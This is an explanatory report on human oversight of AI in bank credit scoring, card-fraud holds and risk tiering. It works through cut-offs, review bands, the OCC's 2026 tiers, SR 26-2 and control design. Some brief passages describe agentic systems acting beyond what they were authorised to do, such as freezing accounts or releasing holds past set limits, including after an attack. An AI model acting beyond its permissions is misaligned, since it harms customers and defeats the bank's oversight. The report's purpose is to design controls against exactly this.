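# Human oversight of high-impact AI decisions in lending, fraud review and risk scoring

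## How AI takes part in lending, fraud and risk decisions

Banks and other lenders use artificial intelligence (AI) to estimate whether a borrower will repay, whether a payment is fraudulent, and how much risk a customer or account carries. The AI usually produces a score, and a further step turns that score into an outcome the customer notices, such as a refused loan or a blocked card. Human oversight means people checking, correcting or stopping those outcomes. Supervisors, the public bodies that inspect banks, expect more oversight where a mistake would do more harm. Judging whether a bank has enough of it requires knowing where in the process AI and people are involved.

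### From a loan application to an answer

A person applies to an online lender for a $10,000 personal loan. The lender collects an application form, checks the applicant's identity and gets their file from a credit bureau, a company that records how people have repaid past debts. It may also review a few months of bank transactions. The lender has trained a model on past loans with known outcomes. The model uses the applicant's data to estimate *p*, the probability that the applicant will default (stop repaying) within a set period, often a year or two.

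Lenders usually convert *p* into a score on which higher means safer. A common recipe starts from the odds of repayment, (1 − *p*)/*p*, and adds a fixed number of points each time the odds double. If the lender puts 600 points at odds of 30 to 1 and adds 20 points per doubling, then

score = 600 + 20 × log₂(odds ÷ 30).

An applicant with a 4% chance of default has odds of 24 to 1 and scores 594.

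That number affects nothing until someone picks a cut-off, the score at which the outcome changes. If a repaid loan earns the lender $600 and a default costs it $9,000, lending is profitable on average only if *p* is below 600/9,600, or 6.25%. That corresponds to odds of 15 to 1 and a score of 580. A lender that fully trusted its model would approve everyone above 580 and decline everyone below. Many lenders prefer two cut-offs, because a small error in a score near a single cut-off can change the decision. This lender might approve applicants who score 600 or more, decline those below 560, and refer everyone in between to an underwriter, an employee who judges loan applications. The applicant with 594 points would go to the underwriter, who might ask for payslips before approving or declining the loan. Lenders also apply fixed policy rules, so a failed identity check ends the application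 whatever the score.

People chose those cut-offs. If a credit committee raises the lower one from 560 to 570, applicants who score between the two will be refused instead of referred, even though the model has not changed. A review of the model alone will miss this.

The referral band also protects only applicants whose scores fall within it. If the bureau files a stranger's unpaid debt under an applicant's name and the estimate rises from 3% to 13%, the score drops from 602 to 557. The applicant then moves from automatic approval to automatic refusal without an underwriter reviewing the application.

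How much of a lending decision is automated depends on the loan. In 2025 the European Central Bank (ECB) held workshops on credit scoring and fraud detection with 13 of the banks it supervises. According to the ECB's summary, *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), the banks said their credit models mostly support human decisions, but that they sometimes automate decisions on small retail loans. These are the banks' own accounts, which the ECB did not present as a supervisory assessment.

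### From a card payment to release, hold or block

When a customer taps a card, the bank that issued it has to respond while the customer waits at the till. A fraud model uses the amount, merchant, country, device and number of payments in the past hour to compare the payment with the card's history and known patterns of fraud. A higher fraud score usually means a higher risk. On a scale up to 999, a bank might release payments that score below 700, block those that score 900 or more, and place a fraud hold on the rest. A fraud hold is a temporary block on a payment or account while the bank checks its suspicion. The bank may text the customer to ask whether they made the payment, or it may put the alert in a queue for an investigator, who closes, escalates or reports it. Banks call the investigator's decision the alert disposition.

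Card payments go through too quickly for a person to review each one, so people mostly get involved afterwards. The 13 banks that spoke to the ECB said their fraud models run in real time and raise alerts for expert investigators to follow up. Every bank kept some human involvement, though this could mean oversight after the event, such as when a client had complained. In lending, an underwriter can act before the applicant hears anything, but a hold on a payment has already taken effect by the time an investigator opens the alert.

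The two possible errors also differ in how easily the bank can undo them. Money lost to a fraudulent payment may never be recovered. A mistaken hold often causes a genuine customer only a few awkward minutes, but the harm is much greater if the frozen account holds this month's rent.

### One score, three degrees of influence

The applicant with 594 points could apply to three lenders that use the score differently. At the first, the underwriter reads the whole file, and the score informs the decision as one item among several. At the second, the underwriter's screen opens with a recommendation based on the score, which steers the decision. To depart from the recommendation, which is called an override, the underwriter must write a justification. At the third, software compares 594 with a cut-off of 580 and sends out the approval, so the score alone determines the decision. All three lenders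 could run the same model, and a technical test of it would give the same result at each.

Human oversight is hardest to judge when AI steers a decision that a person formally makes. If underwriters agree with the AI's recommendation 99 times in 100, either the model is very good or the underwriters have developed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. An outsider cannot tell which from the agreement rate alone.

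In 2024, Michael Hsu, then acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, described a similar progression over time, citing electronic trading as a precedent. ABA Banking Journal reported in *Hsu* (2024) that he expected AI first to supply inputs to human decisions, then to work as a co-pilot, and finally to act as an agent on people's behalf. He expected the consequences of weak controls to become much more serious at each step, and he wanted banks to settle controls and accountability before taking each one.

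An AI tool can start to influence a bank's credit decisions without the bank noticing. Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a bank buys a tool for financial spreading, which means copying a company's accounts into a standard format. The tool begins to flag loan conditions that the borrower is close to breaching, then drafts parts of the credit memo. Portfolio managers come to rely on its alerts, and risk ratings start to move with its output. Nobody decided to make the tool part of the credit decision, or updated the credit policy or the list of models. The scenario is a good reason to focus more on how staff use a tool's output today than on why the bank bought it.

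### Predictive, generative and agentic AI

Three kinds of AI turn up in these processes, and they fail in different ways.

- **Predictive models** score or classify. The credit model above is one. It can go wrong through bad data, through bias, or because the world has drifted away from the loans on which the lender trained it.
- **Generative AI** produces text or other content, for example a summary of a company's accounts for a credit memo. It can state things that appear nowhere in the source material.
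- **Agentic AI** carries out steps and takes actions without a person directing each one. An agent might notice a suspicious transfer, freeze the account, message the customer and lift the freeze when the reply looks right. Its characteristic failure is doing something that nobody authorised it to do.

A single vendor's platform may combine all three, as Legal 500 points out.

Sophistication is a poor guide to danger. The OCC made this point in November 2026, when it gave its examiners a framework for looking at generative and agentic AI. By the account in National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"*, the agency considers that a simple rules-based agent with power to start transactions may carry more risk than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. ("Super intelligence" here means AI in general. US federal agencies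 adopted the term after an executive order in the autumn of 2026, as Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) explains.)

Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI's impact on banking*, report that the 13 banks in the ECB's 2025 workshops still generally used predictive models to produce credit and fraud scores. The banks mainly used models built from decision trees for both tasks, and used neural networks mainly for fraud. No bank let a model keep learning by itself after deployment, and none used generative AI for either task.

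### How widely banks use it

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes common rules for banks in the European Union, found in *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) that 92% of EU banks were deploying AI. Pedro Machado, a member of the European Central Bank's Supervisory Board, put the share among large supervised banks at more than 85% in *Technology is neutral, governance is not* (2026). Both figures include any use of AI, even a tool that summarises meetings.

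The ECB's workshop papers allow a rough estimate of how many large banks use AI for credit scoring and fraud detection. The ten workshop banks with AI credit scoring made up about 67% of the large banks that reported such a system in live use, and the ten with AI fraud detection made up about 26% of those that reported one. This implies that, of the 110 banks that reported for 2024, around 15 used AI for credit scoring and 38 for fraud detection, or roughly one in seven and one in three. However, the EBA's *Special topic* on AI, based on 2024 survey data, found that most EU banks already used AI in both areas. The EBA surveyed a different set of banks, and differing definitions of AI probably also explain part of the gap. Singh and colleagues note that it remains unclear whether logistic regression, a statistical method that lenders have used for decades, counts as AI under the EU's AI Act.

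The EBA's 2025 factsheet reports that 55% of surveyed banks used general-purpose or agentic AI in consumer-facing processes. Detecting suspicious activity and notifying people of it was among the most common uses. The ECB, however, found no generative AI in fraud detection. The findings most likely differ because the EBA counted tools used around the fraud score, such as those that alert the customer, while the ECB asked what produces the score.

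The US evidence is less specific. The OCC's December 2025 risk report, as summarised in regreport.info's *OCC system risk report emphasizes innovation; economic, cyber risks eyed* (2025), refers only to "some banks" that use sophisticated models to improve underwriting and detect fraud in real time.

### Where a person can stand

Human-in-the-loop means that a person reviews and approves an output or action before it takes effect. The underwriter who reviews applications in the referral band is in the loop. Human-on-the-loop means that a person monitors a running system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. An analyst who sees the number of card holds triple within an hour and can switch off the faulty rule is on the loop. The OCC uses both terms in roughly these senses in its November framework (Crowell & Moring, *OCC's AI Examiner Framework*, 2026).

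A third form, review on appeal, has a person look at the case afresh only after a customer contests the outcome, so it misses errors that nobody contests. People who were wrongly refused may complain, but many will go elsewhere, and those wrongly approved for a loan they cannot afford have no reason to complain until much later.

One process can contain all three forms. The online lender has a person in the loop for scores from 560 to 599, may have someone on the loop for automatic approvals and refusals, and can offer an appeal to anyone it declines. A bank's claim that "we have a human in the loop" is therefore not very informative unless the bank specifies in which cases the person is involved and when. The ECB found that banks interpreted the phrase differently, and for some it meant only explaining a credit decision to a customer who asked. That meaning is too broad to be useful, since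 an employee can explain a refusal without having any power to change it.

Two European Banking Authority officials have called for closer human oversight of AI in credit assessment than in fraud detection. In interviews for *Bank CEOs' AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs* (The Business Times, May 2026), Ruta Merkeviciute, the authority's head of digital finance, said people should check AI credit assessments at several points in a chain of AI steps, not only at the end. Her colleague Alain Otaegui accepted a high degree of automation in fraud detection and identity checks, as long as banks keep "some minimum level of human on the loop".

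### Laws, guidance and examiners' manuals

Demands for human oversight differ widely in legal force. A law, meaning a statute or a regulation made under one, binds the bank, and a court or agency can penalise a breach. For example, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons for an adverse action, which is a refusal of credit or certain unfavourable changes to its terms.

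In April 2026 the US federal banking agencies issued new guidance on model risk management, which is how banks test, approve and monitor the quantitative models they rely on. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, and the agencies planned a separate request for information on banks' use of AI, according to the OCC (2026). Legal 500 warns lenders not to read that omission as permission. Guidance describes what supervisors expect but lacks the force of law, so it can't exempt a technology from supervision by leaving it out.

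An examiner's manual sets out what a supervisor's staff should look at during an inspection. The OCC's is the *Comptroller's Handbook*, and its November 2026 AI framework is also a resource for examiners. Crowell & Moring stress that the framework creates no new requirements and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. A sensible bank will still read it to learn what examiners will ask. An agency can rewrite its own instructions far more easily than a legislature can change a statute. In October 2025, the OCC announced that from January 2026 it would drop all examination requirements for community banks (those with under $30 billion in assets) that came from its own policy rather than from statute or regulation (ABA Banking Journal, *OCC to ease examination, licensing requirements for community banks*, 2025).

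Who does the inspecting depends on the lender's licence:

- The OCC supervises national banks, along with federal savings associations and the federally licensed branches of foreign banks.
- State-chartered banks answer to their state's banking department and to a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.
- Nonbank lenders answer mainly to the states that license them, and the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau can examine some of them, mortgage and payday lenders among them.
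- In the EU, the ECB directly supervises the largest euro-area banks, while national authorities supervise most of the others.

A national bank, a state bank and an online lender could buy the same credit model and face three different sets of inspectors, although the Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies to all three.

Every AI use in a well-run bank gets baseline procedures such as an inventory entry, a named owner and basic monitoring. Augmented procedures are deeper controls or examination steps added to this baseline. They require money and staff time, so no bank can apply them to everything. Whether an AI output needs them depends on its impact, meaning how much harm a wrong output could do to a customer, the institution or its legal compliance, and how hard that harm is to undo. A fraud score that only sets the order of an investigator's queue has less impact than the same score when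 it automatically freezes accounts. Banks and supervisors commonly express such differences as risk tiers.

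## Sorting AI uses by impact

Banks assign a tier to each use of an AI system, because the same system can have both harmless and harmful uses. A fraud score used both to order an investigator's queue and to freeze accounts needs two entries on the bank's list, and will probably end up in two tiers. In its November framework, the OCC (2026) suggests sorting uses by the potential consequences of a failure, the degree of human oversight and the "transfer of agency", which is roughly how much power to act the bank has given the system. To assign a tier, a bank mostly has to find out what happens after the AI produces its output.

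### Six steps, applied to one tool

Suppose a bank licenses an assistant for its card-fraud team. The assistant reads each held payment, writes a short summary for the investigator and marks the payment as probably genuine or probably fraudulent. If the payment is under $200 and marked probably genuine, the assistant also lifts the hold itself.

The bank starts by listing its AI uses, which here are advising investigators on every hold and releasing small holds. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the OCC has in mind an inventory that links each use to its owner, provider, permissions, deployment status, monitoring and fallback. The law firm advises banks to list each agent that a provider runs for them as a separate use. An agent with two jobs should likewise have two entries.

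Next, the bank writes down what each output does in testable terms. For example, an auditor can check "lifts holds on card payments below $200 and cannot unfreeze accounts" against the system's logs, while "supports fraud operations" is too vague to check. The OCC also suggests recording what a system is not designed to do.

The third step is to ask whom a wrong output would harm. Mayer Brown reads the OCC as implying that this includes customers, counterparties, markets, critical operations and the bank itself. It helps to estimate the harm from each kind of error separately. Suppose the assistant handles 10,000 small holds a month, of which 2,000 are on fraudulent payments averaging $150. If it releases 2% of the fraudulent payments, 40 payments totaling $6,000 go to criminals. If it leaves 2% of the 8,000 genuine payments on hold, 160 customers have to wait for an investigator.

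The next question is whether the bank can undo the harm. An investigator can lift a mistaken hold in minutes, but a payment released to a criminal can rarely be recovered, and a refund only moves the loss from the customer to the bank. A remedy that depends on the victim noticing the error should count for little at this step, because many victims never notice.

In the fifth step, the bank should judge the system's authority by its permissions. The assistant's instructions may limit it to payments under $200, but if its login allows it to lift any hold, a faulty instruction or a successful attack could release a payment of $20,000. The person filling in the form should get the permissions from whoever administers access, because the vendor's brochure will describe only the intended use.

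Finally, the bank asks how heavily staff rely on the output. Officially, the assistant only advises investigators on the larger holds. That is accurate if investigators read the whole case before looking at the assistant's mark. But if they sort the queue by the mark and release everything labelled genuine, the assistant is in practice making the decision, and the bank should rate the use accordingly.

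Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists the OCC's nine factors. Five match the steps above: how serious the decision is, whether the bank can reverse it, how it affects customers and finances, how autonomous the system is and what its permissions allow. The other four are the sensitivity of the data, explainability, provenance (for example, whether the bank built the model or rents it) and the system's links with other systems. Explainability matters legally in lending, and Legal 500 reports that the OCC asks whether staff can trace an output to a rationale good enough for an adverse action notice. A bank may go through the factors before deployment and again whenever the use changes materially.

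### The OCC's four tiers

The framework came out on 4 November 2026 with a bulletin, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), titled after the agency's name for AI. The OCC uses the term for everything that US law already called artificial intelligence, together with the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", so an ordinary credit-scoring model can count as super intelligence.

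The OCC sets out four tiers, which Crowell & Moring reproduce with their profiles and examples. All of them are illustrative.

| Tier | Typical profile | The OCC's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Critical | Acts directly, with partial or full autonomy; high customer or financial impact; hard or impossible to reverse | Autonomous payment agent; real-time credit decisions; release of fraud holds; market access |
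| 2: High | Acts directly or carries great weight in a decision; a person on the loop; moderate to high impact | AI-assisted underwriting; customer messages that an agent initiates; disposition of money-laundering alerts; code assistance for changes to internal code or data access |
| 3: Moderate | Supports a decision, with a person always in the loop; limited data sensitivity; reversible | Summaries of internal documents for credit memos; agent-assisted research |
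| 4: Low | Takes no direct action; no exposure of customer or financial data; people fully in control | Internal productivity tools; code assistance; general questions from employees |

Legal 500 describes the method as scoring each use on several factors. National Law Review points out that the OCC prescribes no formula for combining the scores and no fixed set of controls for each tier. A bank has to decide for itself how to handle a use that fits one profile on autonomy and another on reversibility.

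Averaging factor scores is a poor way to sort AI uses by impact, because low scores can hide severe ones. Suppose a bank scores four factors from 1 (mild) to 4 (severe), and an agent gets 4 for customer impact, 4 for irreversibility, 1 for data sensitivity and 1 for explainability. The average is 2.5, the middle of the scale, even though the system can do serious and permanent damage. Low data sensitivity does not make a lost payment recoverable. A safer rule is to base the tier on consequence, reversibility and authority, and let the remaining factors raise it but never lower it.

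The OCC describes its tiered framework as more applicable to generative and agentic AI, and refers other AI models to the April 2026 guidance on model risk management. Most credit scores come from predictive models, so a lender that approves cards instantly with a conventional score needs both documents. It will recognise its process in the Tier 1 example, but could easily miss that the principles for the model itself are in the April 2026 guidance.

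### Eight common uses

The OCC's examples cover six of the eight uses below. The tiers for the other two, placing a fraud hold and quoting balances through a chatbot, are inferences from the OCC's profiles, and a careful bank could assign different tiers.

| Use | Assumed set-up | Tier | Basis | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant card approval | Software approves or declines with no reviewer | 1 | OCC example (real-time credit decisions) | The decision takes effect at once, and many people wrongly refused never contest it |
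| AI-assisted mortgage underwriting | AI recommends, an underwriter decides | 2 | OCC example | The recommendation carries great weight in a large decision |
| Summaries for credit memos | An analyst checks each summary against the accounts | 3 | OCC example | The analyst can correct a mistake before anyone lends on it |
| Placing a fraud hold | The system holds one payment, and the customer can clear it by text | 2 | Inference | The system acts directly, but the bank can usually undo the harm |
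| Releasing a fraud hold | An agent releases the payment without approval | 1 | OCC example | The money may be unrecoverable |
| Closing a money-laundering alert | An agent closes alerts while analysts monitor it | 2 | OCC example | A wrong closure can hide a crime and put the bank in breach of the law |
| Chatbot quoting balances | The chatbot answers customers from account records | 2 | Inference | A wrong figure reaches the customer unchecked |
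| Staff drafting help | Employees draft internal notes without customer data | 4 | OCC example (internal productivity tools) | The employee controls the text, and nothing happens automatically |

Wrongly placing a hold only delays a payment, but wrongly releasing one can complete a theft. The $200 limit on the fraud team's assistant keeps the expected loss small, at $6,000 a month in the example, so the bank might argue that its small releases belong in Tier 2. But once criminals discover that small payments go through without an investigator, they can split a large theft into many small ones, and the error rate from last year's data will no longer apply. Tier 1 is the more prudent choice unless the bank also caps the total that the assistant can release per card and per day.

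Placing a hold is rated Tier 2 only if the hold is narrow. A system that freezes a whole account on a Friday evening, when the fraud team is away until Monday, can leave a customer without money for food or rent over the weekend. Such a system belongs in Tier 1 because unfreezing the account on Monday doesn't undo that harm.

The balance chatbot is the hardest of the eight to place. The OCC's nearest example is a message that an agent initiates, whereas here the customer asks first. I place it in Tier 2 because it handles account data, which rules out Tier 4, and nobody approves its answers, which rules out Tier 3. The OCC warns about hallucinations, or invented statements, on fees, rates and account status. National Law Review adds that a wrong balance could breach consumer protection law. The customer might also spend money they do not have and pay an overdraft fee. A bank can make such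 errors much rarer by copying the figure from its ledger into a fixed sentence instead of letting the model generate it. It would then have a reasonable case for lighter controls within Tier 2.

The OCC places money-laundering alerts in Tier 2, which makes sense only if people are monitoring the agent that handles them. An agent that closes alerts with no one monitoring it fits Tier 1 better, because a closed alert normally leaves the queue and a mistake can go unnoticed for years.

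A change in the system's authority alone can move a use from one tier to another. In the table, the mortgage system recommends and an underwriter decides, which puts it in Tier 2. If the lender lets the system send approvals and refusals itself for loans under $150,000, the model, data and applicants stay the same, but the system becomes a real-time credit decision-maker for those loans, and they belong in Tier 1. If the lender instead removes the recommendation and has the system only summarise payslips and bank statements, which the underwriter then checks, the use resembles the summaries for credit memos in Tier 3. However, Tier 3 is for uses with limited data sensitivity, and applicants' personal finances are sensitive, so some banks would sensibly keep even this version in Tier 2.

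### Materiality in the US model guidance

The Federal Reserve issued its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (letter SR 26-2) in April 2026, jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The guidance distinguishes models by materiality, which depends on exposure and purpose, rather than by numbered tiers. Exposure is how much a model's output matters to the bank's business decisions, which a bank can measure by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio. Purpose is a qualitative judgement about what the model is for. The agencies generally attach more risk to models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks.

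Materiality is separate from inherent risk, which depends on the model's complexity, assumptions and data. The bank considers both to judge overall model risk. A simple scorecard used for a $10 billion mortgage book has low inherent risk and high materiality. A complex neural network that predicts how many customers will visit a branch next week has high inherent risk and low materiality. Even a sound and accurate model can carry high risk if the bank misuses it.

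This method is suited to its intended purpose of judging how badly a model could hurt the bank, but it is less reliable at identifying harm to customers. For example, a bank with $40 billion in loans might use a model to refuse 9,000 people a year in a $30 million programme of small emergency loans. The programme makes up 0.075% of the loan book, so the bank's exposure is tiny. The bank might still call the model material because its purpose is to manage credit risk, but the size of the exposure wouldn't require it to. Under the OCC's tiers, the same automated refusals would look critical or high because of their effect on applicants.

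The agencies also define "model" narrowly, excluding deterministic rule-based processes with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A simple program that starts payments under fixed rules therefore falls outside the definition, although the OCC uses a nearly identical case as an example of high risk. The agencies expect a bank's wider risk management to determine suitable controls for tools outside the guidance, but a bank that builds its AI inventory from its list of models can still miss some of its highest-risk systems.

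### Singapore and the US states

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed assessing AI uses on three dimensions in draft guidelines it published for consultation in November 2025. Impact is the effect on the institution, its customers and others. Complexity covers the technology and how novel its use is. Reliance covers the system's autonomy and how much people are involved. The guidelines may have changed since the draft, so firms would need to check the current text before basing a form on it.

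The Singapore draft improves on SR 26-2 by making reliance a separate dimension. A bank must then ask whether its underwriters still form their own view, which it cannot tell from portfolio size. The draft and the OCC differ more over complexity. The OCC advises against classifying uses by technical sophistication, while the draft counts complexity towards the overall rating.

Both positions are defensible, because complexity affects how likely an error is and how hard it is to find, but has much less effect on how much harm it does. A bank can follow both by basing the level of human oversight on impact and reliance, and the amount of technical testing on complexity. The simple rule-based payment program would then get close oversight and fairly light testing. If the bank added the three dimensions together, the program's low complexity would lower its rating, which is the mistake the OCC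 is trying to prevent.

State-chartered banks and state-licensed lenders in the United States can also consult the AI examination framework that the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), the association of state financial regulators, issued in September 2026. An OCC tier has no official standing with a state examiner, but a state bank can still use the OCC's tiers internally if it keeps its answers to the underlying questions on file. The answers are needed because "Tier 2" means little under another regulator's method, while an entry such as "declines applicants without review, about 9,000 a year, no automatic second look" is useful under any of them.

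### How sorting goes wrong

The OCC lists general code assistance in Tier 4 but assistance with changes to internal code or data access in Tier 2, so a bank that rates a coding assistant by its name can misclassify it. Crowell & Moring conclude that a tool's classification should follow its permissions and its possible effect on live systems. In lending, an assistant that helps a programmer write a spreadsheet macro can do little damage, but one that edits the program applying the lender's cut-offs could turn thousands of referrals into refusals with a single wrong digit. New York's Department of Financial Services also noted in May 2026 that secure programming may include extra testing and human oversight of AI-written code before a firm puts it into use.

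A system's sophistication is a poor guide to its impact. A committee that focuses only on the most advanced model may spend months reviewing an internal drafting tool while leaving a crude rule that blocks transfers to new payees unexamined.

Counting a nominal reviewer as a safeguard is harder to spot, because the form looks complete. In the OCC's tiers, human review is both a control on the AI and one reason for placing a use in a lower tier. A bank that writes "an analyst approves every output" may be able to move a use from Tier 2 to Tier 3, and it then has less reason to find out whether the analyst is checking anything. An investigator who approves 300 releases in a seven-and-a-half-hour shift has an average of 90 seconds for each, including the time it takes to open the case.

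Crowell & Moring report that the OCC warns against reducing the human role to "a nominal click". National Law Review lists what a reviewer may need: expertise, information, capacity, and the authority to reject, change or stop an action. A bank can protect itself by rating each use twice. The first rating assumes no reviewer, which shows how much depends on the review. The second counts the reviewer only where the bank has evidence that the review catches errors. If the two ratings are far apart, the bank's case that the use is safe depends mostly on the reviewer.

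A good form completed at the start cannot prevent an AI tool from later drifting from advising to deciding. For example, the tool for copying company accounts gradually came to influence risk ratings. The OCC suggests that a use approved for internal research may need further review before it reaches customers or affects decisions. It also warns that a bank may have to treat activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure, even when the result looks reasonable. Vendors can also cause drift by adding AI functions to a product the bank already uses. A vendor may itself depend on AI from another company that the bank has no contract with and may not know about.

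Ordinary change control will catch a new permission or a software update, but not a change in how analysts work. If analysts used to open the company's accounts before reading the AI's summary and now read only the summary, the summary has become the basis for lending even though the software is the same. SR 26-2 suggests that banks monitor the conditions under which a model they deem immaterial could become material. A bank can do the same for every AI use by writing the trigger into the original entry, such as "rate again if analysts stop attaching the source accounts to the memo", so that the owner of the use knows what to watch for.

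Rating uses one at a time also hides the risks they share. A bank may have a dozen Tier 3 summarising tools that all run on one vendor's model. If an update makes that model drop negative signs from company accounts, all twelve tools will make the same error, and comparing two summaries won't reveal it because they will agree. The OCC includes interdependencies as one of its factors, and SR 26-2 recommends assessing model risk in aggregate as well as model by model. The bank should therefore also rate the shared model, based on what would happen if every use of it failed at once.

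### Judgement against fixed lists

Two competent people can apply the OCC's profiles to the balance chatbot and put it in different tiers. Mistakes are likely to favor the lower tier, because the team that wants to launch a tool often fills in the form, and a lower tier means less testing, fewer approvals and an earlier launch. The official documents do little to counter that incentive. Mayer Brown notes that the OCC's language is largely permissive, describing what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. Under SR 26-2, the bank itself decides which of its models are immaterial.

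A fixed list of high-risk uses, such as the one in the EU's AI Act, removes much of this discretion, but lists go out of date. The Federal Reserve's previous general letter on model risk, issued in 2011, stayed in place for 15 years, during which generative AI went from nonexistent to commonplace in banks. The OCC calls its framework a "living document" and expects to revise it as the technology and its uses change. Lists also encourage firms to relabel their tools. If "credit decisioning" is on the list and "underwriting support" is not, firms will describe more of their tools as underwriting support.

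The risk that a list will go out of date is a good reason to revise it often, but a much weaker reason to let the people who want to launch a tool choose its tier. A bank can keep a short list of actions that always start in Tier 1 or 2, whatever the technology: deciding on credit without review, moving money, releasing a hold, closing an alert, and telling a customer something about their account. The bank can use its judgement to raise a use above its starting tier, but lowering it requires written reasons and the agreement of someone outside the business line.

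The person to ask is an expert who can provide what SR 26-2 calls "effective challenge", with enough knowledge to criticise a model, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing to get it changed. The bank can also measure how subjective its tiers are by having two people, one of them from the business line, rate the same 20 uses separately. If they disagree on two, the bank can settle those cases by discussion. If they disagree on nine and the business line's rating is lower in eight, the bank is under-rating its uses and should re-rate the rest of its inventory.

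## What is added for higher-impact uses, and how binding it is

Sorting AI uses into tiers matters only if the tier changes what the bank does. The OCC says only that a bank's control intensity "could increase" with the consequences of an AI agent's failure or misuse. Mayer Brown quotes the agency's aim as "a graduated control model". But the OCC assigns no fixed controls to any tier, so a bank that has put instant card approvals in Tier 1 still has to decide which controls to add to its baseline.

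### The OCC's six pillars

The OCC groups sixteen control areas, which it calls components, under six pillars:

- Purpose covers what the system may do.
- Risk covers the consequences if an output or action is wrong. The tiers belong here.
- Control covers the safeguards against unauthorised or unsafe actions, among them human oversight, model risk management, data governance, privacy and cybersecurity.
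- Oversight covers who monitors the system and who answers for it.
- Resilience covers whether the bank can detect a failure, contain it, recover and put things right while critical work continues.
- Assurance covers the evidence that controls still work, which comes from testing, records, vendor management, internal audit and independent challenge.

Human oversight appears under both Control and Oversight. A bank should know whether the person it has assigned is in the loop and can prevent a mistake, or is on the loop and can often only limit its effects.

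Examiners are not to treat AI as a separate risk category, so a bank can extend its existing credit, compliance and operations procedures to cover AI. The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework, and states that a human reviewed, edited and approved it. A bank might handle a Tier 3 document in much the same way.

### Baseline and augmented controls compared

The table compares two systems: a tool that helps staff draft internal notes without using customer data, and a system that approves or declines card applications in real time. It shows one reasonable way to apply the OCC's components, and a bank could defend a different one.

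| Control | Drafting tool (baseline) | Real-time credit decision (augmented) | Failure the addition prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before launch | The owner signs off after a standard security check | People outside the lending business approve it at several stages, and again after a material change | A launch date wins out over an unsolved problem |
| Limits on the system | No customer data and no power to send or change anything | Loan limits, minimum permissions, automatic stops, referral of unclear cases | One fault produces thousands of wrong decisions |
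| Independent testing | Staff try it on typical tasks | Testers who did not build it check accuracy, stated reasons and differences between groups of applicants | The builder's blind spot reaches customers |
| Human review | The employee reads the draft before using it | Underwriters decide referred cases and recheck a sample of automatic ones | Errors that look normal to the software stand |
| Monitoring | An occasional look at usage and complaints | Frequent measurements with alarm levels, plus a search for rare, severe errors | A bad data feed runs for days |
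| Records | Ordinary system logs | Inputs, score, model version, cut-off, reasons and any override, for every application | The bank cannot explain a refusal or find the people it harmed |
| Fallback and shutdown | Staff write the note themselves | A named person can stop the system, and a tested substitute exists | A faulty system keeps running because the bank has nothing else |
| Customer remediation | Seldom relevant | The bank finds everyone affected, assesses each person's harm and checks that it has put things right | Only people who complain get help |
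| Audit | Part of the general technology audit | A dedicated audit tests the controls themselves | Controls exist only on paper |

Morrison Foerster report that the OCC envisions approval authority at "meaningful lifecycle gates", meaning points at which somebody can still say no. The card lender might put a gate before each of four steps: buying the system, testing it on real applicants' data, launching it to 5% of applicants, and launching it to everyone. Suppose the lender receives 2,000 applications a day and normally approves 60% of them. If the system gives the wrong reason in every refusal letter, the 5% launch would expose 40 people a day to the error, compared with 800 in a full launch.

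Once the system is live, built-in limits provide much of the control that a person can't exercise fast enough. National Law Review lists several that the OCC mentions for AI agents, and most suit any automated decision. Least-privilege permissions give a system only the access its job requires, and a rate limit caps how many actions it can take in a given time. A circuit breaker stops the system automatically when a measurement leaves its normal range, and a kill switch lets a person stop it.

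A circuit breaker needs a threshold. Suppose the lender's breaker trips whenever the approval rate over a block of 200 applications falls below 50% or rises above 70%. If the true rate is 60%, chance alone gives the measured rate a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 200), or about 3.5 percentage points, so the breaker will trip by accident in roughly one block in 300, about once a month. In practice it will trip somewhat more often, because the mix of applicants changes through the day. If a credit bureau starts sending blank payment histories and the approval rate drops to 35%, the breaker will almost certainly trip at the end of the first full block, after about 50 wrong refusals. Someone reading a report the next morning would find the same fault after about 500.

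Limits on the data an AI tool can use matter as well as limits on its actions. Quartz (2026) reported that US examiners were paying particular attention to whether AI tools draw on information the tools are not authorized to use. A credit tool that can read customer-service notes might pick up an applicant's remark about a divorce, although US law forbids lenders to discriminate by marital status. The simplest protection is to deny the tool access to the notes.

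Different kinds of AI need different testing. A conventional credit model gives the same score every time for the same data, so a tester can run each case once, but generative AI may give different answers. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports the OCC's view that validation at a single point in time may be insufficient for such systems. If a generative tool gives a made-up reason for refusal in 1 run out of 100, a tester who runs the case 20 times has an 82% chance of never seeing the error. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the tester needs 299 runs. A vendor's update can make those results out of date, so there is good reason to automate the tests.

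The real-time lender has the least flexibility in human review, because a person cannot approve 2,000 instant decisions. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may set the level of human involvement partly by operating volume. The lender has to limit review to cases the software refers, a sample of those it decided alone, and refusals that applicants contest. This assumes that reviewers have the time and authority to change an outcome.

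Even good monitoring of averages will miss some faults. Morrison Foerster also report that the OCC wants attention to low-frequency events that could cause material harm. For example, a new identity check might reject every applicant whose surname contains an apostrophe. If ten such people apply each day, the overall approval rate falls by less than half a percentage point, too little to trip the circuit breaker. Somebody has to look for such errors by comparing groups of applicants and reading complaints.

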